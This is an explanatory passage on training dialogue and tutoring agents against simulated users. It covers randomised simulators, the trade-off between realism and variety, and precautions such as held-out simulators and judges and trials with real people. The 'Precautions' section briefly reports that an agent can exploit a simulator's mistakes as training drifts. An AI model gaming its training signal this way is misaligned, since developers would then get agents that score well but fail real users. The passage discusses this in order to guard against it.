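Robotics gives a reason to doubt the assumption, made so far, that a more realistic simulator is a better one. Engineers train robots in simulations that never match the real world exactly, and they compensate by varying the simulation at random. A robot that has practised with many levels of friction can cope with a real floor, provided the real friction lies within the range it practised on.

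The same could work for pupils. Suppose nobody knows how often real pupils recover after a generic "try again", and the developer draws that rate at random between 10% and 90% for each simulated pupil. If pupils recover 80% of the time after a targeted hint, diagnosis succeeds 30 percentage points more often on average, so the tutor learns to diagnose even though the developer doesn't know the true rate. But if real pupils are at the top of the range and 90% of them recover after "try again", a tutor that always diagnoses would do slightly worse than one that just says "try again", and would take longer.

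Dialogue researchers have also trained agents against very crude simulated users. *Natural Language Generation as Planning under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning* (2016) used one that chose its next action from a table of probabilities, depending on how many details the system had just presented. The main advantage was that the system could try actions that did not appear in the recorded data. However, *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) called the gap between simulators and humans the major limitation of this kind of training.

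Engineers can guess the range of friction, which is a single number, but a developer can vary a simulated user's replies only in ways she has thought of. For instance, the instructor in Lu and Wang's study left out a confusion that many real students had. The experiment by Suh and colleagues included a small test of deliberate variety, using personas based on a published list of difficult behaviours. These personas added almost nothing to the benefit of a real first message.

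Suh and colleagues also describe earlier work on *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. Agents that practise with a varied population of other agents may settle on conventions that people don't share, and so fail to cooperate with them. An agent that practised with a model trained to imitate human players cooperated well with real ones. This suggests that basing simulated partners on human data helps more than simply making them varied.

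But a simulator trained on real users is usually more varied as well as more realistic. The fine-tuned simulator exposed the agent to withheld information and ambiguous requests that the role-played users rarely produced, and the researchers attribute part of the result to this wider range of behaviour. The 13 behaviours in MIMESIS also combine realism and variety, because the researchers derived them from real conversations but made the simulator produce them on demand. Neither study separates the effect of realism from that of variety. A sensible compromise is to learn the range of behaviour from real users and then make the rare, difficult kinds more frequent in training.

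### Precautions

A simulator may become less realistic as the agent trains. The fine-tuned simulator learned how people respond to OpenAI's older models. As the agent changes, it replies in ways those models never did, and the simulator has to extrapolate how a person would react. Suh and colleagues point out that the agent can then exploit the simulator's mistakes. The most direct remedy is to periodically release the agent to some real users, record the conversations and retrain the simulator on them, though this brings back some of the expense that simulation was supposed to save.

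Another remedy is to start from a real conversation and simulate only the next turn or two. If a simulated user has a 10% chance of doing something unrealistic at each turn, 81% of two-turn simulations contain no such mistake, compared with 59% of five-turn ones. But some good moves help only later. A tutor's diagnostic question may show no benefit after one turn but help the student after four, so very short simulations would teach the tutor not to ask it. The developer could also have the simulator estimate its own uncertainty, and give less weight to conversations where that uncertainty is high.

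Screening simulators before a training run also helps. Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of how closely each simulator's messages resembled real ones. Simulators tended to produce better agents if their messages were close to the real ones in meaning and varied in length as real ones do, and if they ended the conversation when the person had. The role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation. Average word length and capitalisation had no relation to the agent's quality. These patterns come from a handful of simulators, so they can help reject a bad one but not choose between two good ones.

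The developer should hold at least one simulator out of training for testing, preferably one trained on different people's messages, and do the same with judges. Adak and colleagues list circularity between simulator and judge among the hazards of simulated students, since neither will reveal the other's mistakes if they share the same biases. A tutor's score should rise with the unfamiliar simulator and judge as well as with the ones it trained with. An agent trained on real transcripts without a simulator makes a useful comparison, because a simulator isn't worth using if it doesn't produce a better agent.

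Finally, developers should test the trained agent against the untrained one with real people before release. Suh and colleagues paid 283 participants $10 each, or $2,830 in total, and the result contradicted a 20-point gain in simulation. A tutoring agent needs a more demanding study, in which pupils take one test before the lessons and another, with new problems, some time afterwards.
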